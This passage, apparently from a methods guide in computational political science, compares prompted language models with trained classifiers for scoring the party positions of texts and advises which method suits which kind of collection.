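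When parties shift, researchers using a trained classifier have to collect new labels and retrain it, while those using a prompted model only have to change the prompt. The model's information about the parties is only as recent as its training data, but adding the missing facts to the prompt can help. In Attia and Chudziak's test, accuracy at placing a single party rose from 22% to 96% when the prompt contained the answer, which shows only that the models could use the scale once they were given the facts. A German researcher could similarly add the parties' latest Wahl-O-Mat answers to the prompt, though nobody seems to have tested whether this improves the scores of texts. Switching to a newer model changes the scale, as retraining a classifier does.

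### Which method for which job

A strong prompted model is the better choice for a few thousand texts, for a country or topic without usable labels, or for posts full of quotations and irony. The researcher should hide the names of authors and outlets from the model, try a second scale, and have people score a random sample.

A trained classifier suits a newspaper archive with millions of articles, or a series that has to remain comparable for years. If the classifier should match the judgments of careful readers, silver labels from a strong language model may be better training data than party or outlet labels, but only a test on hand-labeled texts can show this for a given collection. Party and applause labels remain the natural choice for measuring which party would approve of a text, since they record exactly that.
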